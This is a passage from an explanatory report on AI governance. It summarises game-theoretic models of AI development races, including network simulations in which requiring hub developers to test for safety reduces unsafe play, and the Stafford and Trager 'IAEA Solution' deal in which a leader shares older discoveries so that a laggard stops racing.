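A regulator might also get most of the benefit by changing the conduct of a few developers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu and co-authors, 2022) studies this possibility. "Heterogeneous" here means that developers have different numbers of rivals, not different amounts of compute. Each developer races every rival it is linked to, adds up its payoffs, and sometimes copies a rival that earns more. The table shows the results for a short race.

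| Network | Who competes with whom | Unsafe play |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Everyone with everyone | Dominates the dilemma zone |
| Square lattice | Each developer with four neighbours | Almost the same, with slightly more testing near the top of the zone |
| Scale-free | A few hubs with many rivals, and most developers with few | Much less common across most of the zone |
| Scale-free with clustering | As above, but a developer's rivals often compete with each other too | Least common |

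The payoffs from the short race suggest that hubs matter because they tend to do better when they set a safe example. At a 60% risk, a hub that skips its tests earns 20 × 0.60 = 12 while its 20 rivals are safe, but only 20 × 0.30 = 6 once they copy it. A hub earns 20 × 0.50 = 10 if it tests and its rivals copy it. Near the bottom of the dilemma zone, where the risk is lower, the network helps much less.

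The effect depends on hubs earning more in total because they run more races. Dividing each developer's payoff by its number of rivals, which might represent the cost of competing in each market, gave results close to those for a well-mixed population.

In a test of a targeted rule, the most connected developers (the hubs) had to choose Safe permanently. In a short race with a 50% risk, unsafe play fell sharply once the rule covered the hubs, and extending it to less connected developers soon made little further difference. With a 10% risk, where developers gain by skipping tests, unsafe play declined much more gradually. A regulator that didn't know the risk could therefore apply the rule to the hubs with fairly little loss of innovation.

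In a long race, requiring the most connected developers (the hubs) to test can backfire. Requiring only the largest hub, one developer in 1,000, to test was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even at a 10% risk, where the developers would have earned more by skipping tests.

The networks have 1,000 developers, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and nearly all of them compete with each other. Their situation is closer to the well-mixed case, where making 10% of developers test permanently had very little effect on the rest. Steering the hubs may be more useful among the many companies that build products for separate markets.

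### Sharing knowledge so that a laggard leaves the race

A leader might also persuade its rival to stop racing by sharing older discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models such a deal between two states, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough, transformative AI, for itself. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to acting without one, which usually means racing.

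The deal gives the laggard useful technology without racing, so it gains less by winning. The leader no longer has a rival that gives it a reason to hurry. Both also face fewer accidents, because in this model each state that does research may cause a failure that harms both, while technology that the leader has already tried carries no new risk.

The deal can fail if the gap between the two states is too small or too large. A laggard close behind may refuse to stop because it has a good chance of winning, and a leader far ahead may refuse to share because it has little to fear. In one of the paper's examples, the deal works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. Solving the race with the same values gives the following chances.

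| Laggard's distance behind | Its chance of winning a race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | The laggard prefers to race |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Both accept the deal |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | The leader prefers to race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable and much depends on who wins. If losing were only a quarter as bad in this example, the laggard would accept the deal at any distance, but the leader would never offer it.

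When ordinary discoveries are less valuable, a large enough gap between the leader and the laggard always prevents a race. The laggard stops either on its own, because research isn't worth its cost, or in exchange for the leader's knowledge. The leader shares that knowledge mainly to avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would cause.

Paying the laggard to stop can fail where sharing knowledge works. While the payments continue, the gap grows, and eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten the leader, which can then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the money from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to return to the race. For some parameter values, the knowledge-sharing deal holds even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is secretly doing research.

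The paper's main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up the right to build weapons, and the nuclear powers agreed because some of these countries were close to having a bomb. When the paper was written, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine had done so. But alliances may explain some of this restraint, and studies have found that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. A deal on AI would have the same problem if the shared discoveries also brought the laggard closer to transformative AI.

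Stafford and Trager's deal is compatible with models in which helping a laggard makes the leader less safe, because the deal takes the laggard out of the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 can keep a safety level of 0.6. If it gave away enough knowledge to cut its lead to 0.1, its safety level would fall to 0.2. Under the deal, the lead stays at 0.3 and the laggard stops racing, so the leader could do all its safety work. If the laggard later returned, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.6.

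Helping a laggard therefore has opposite effects depending on whether the laggard stops racing in return. This comparison combines two models because Stafford and Trager don't model the choice of how much to test. They also consider only two states, and a third developer close to the leader could keep up the pressure to skip tests even after the laggard had stopped racing.
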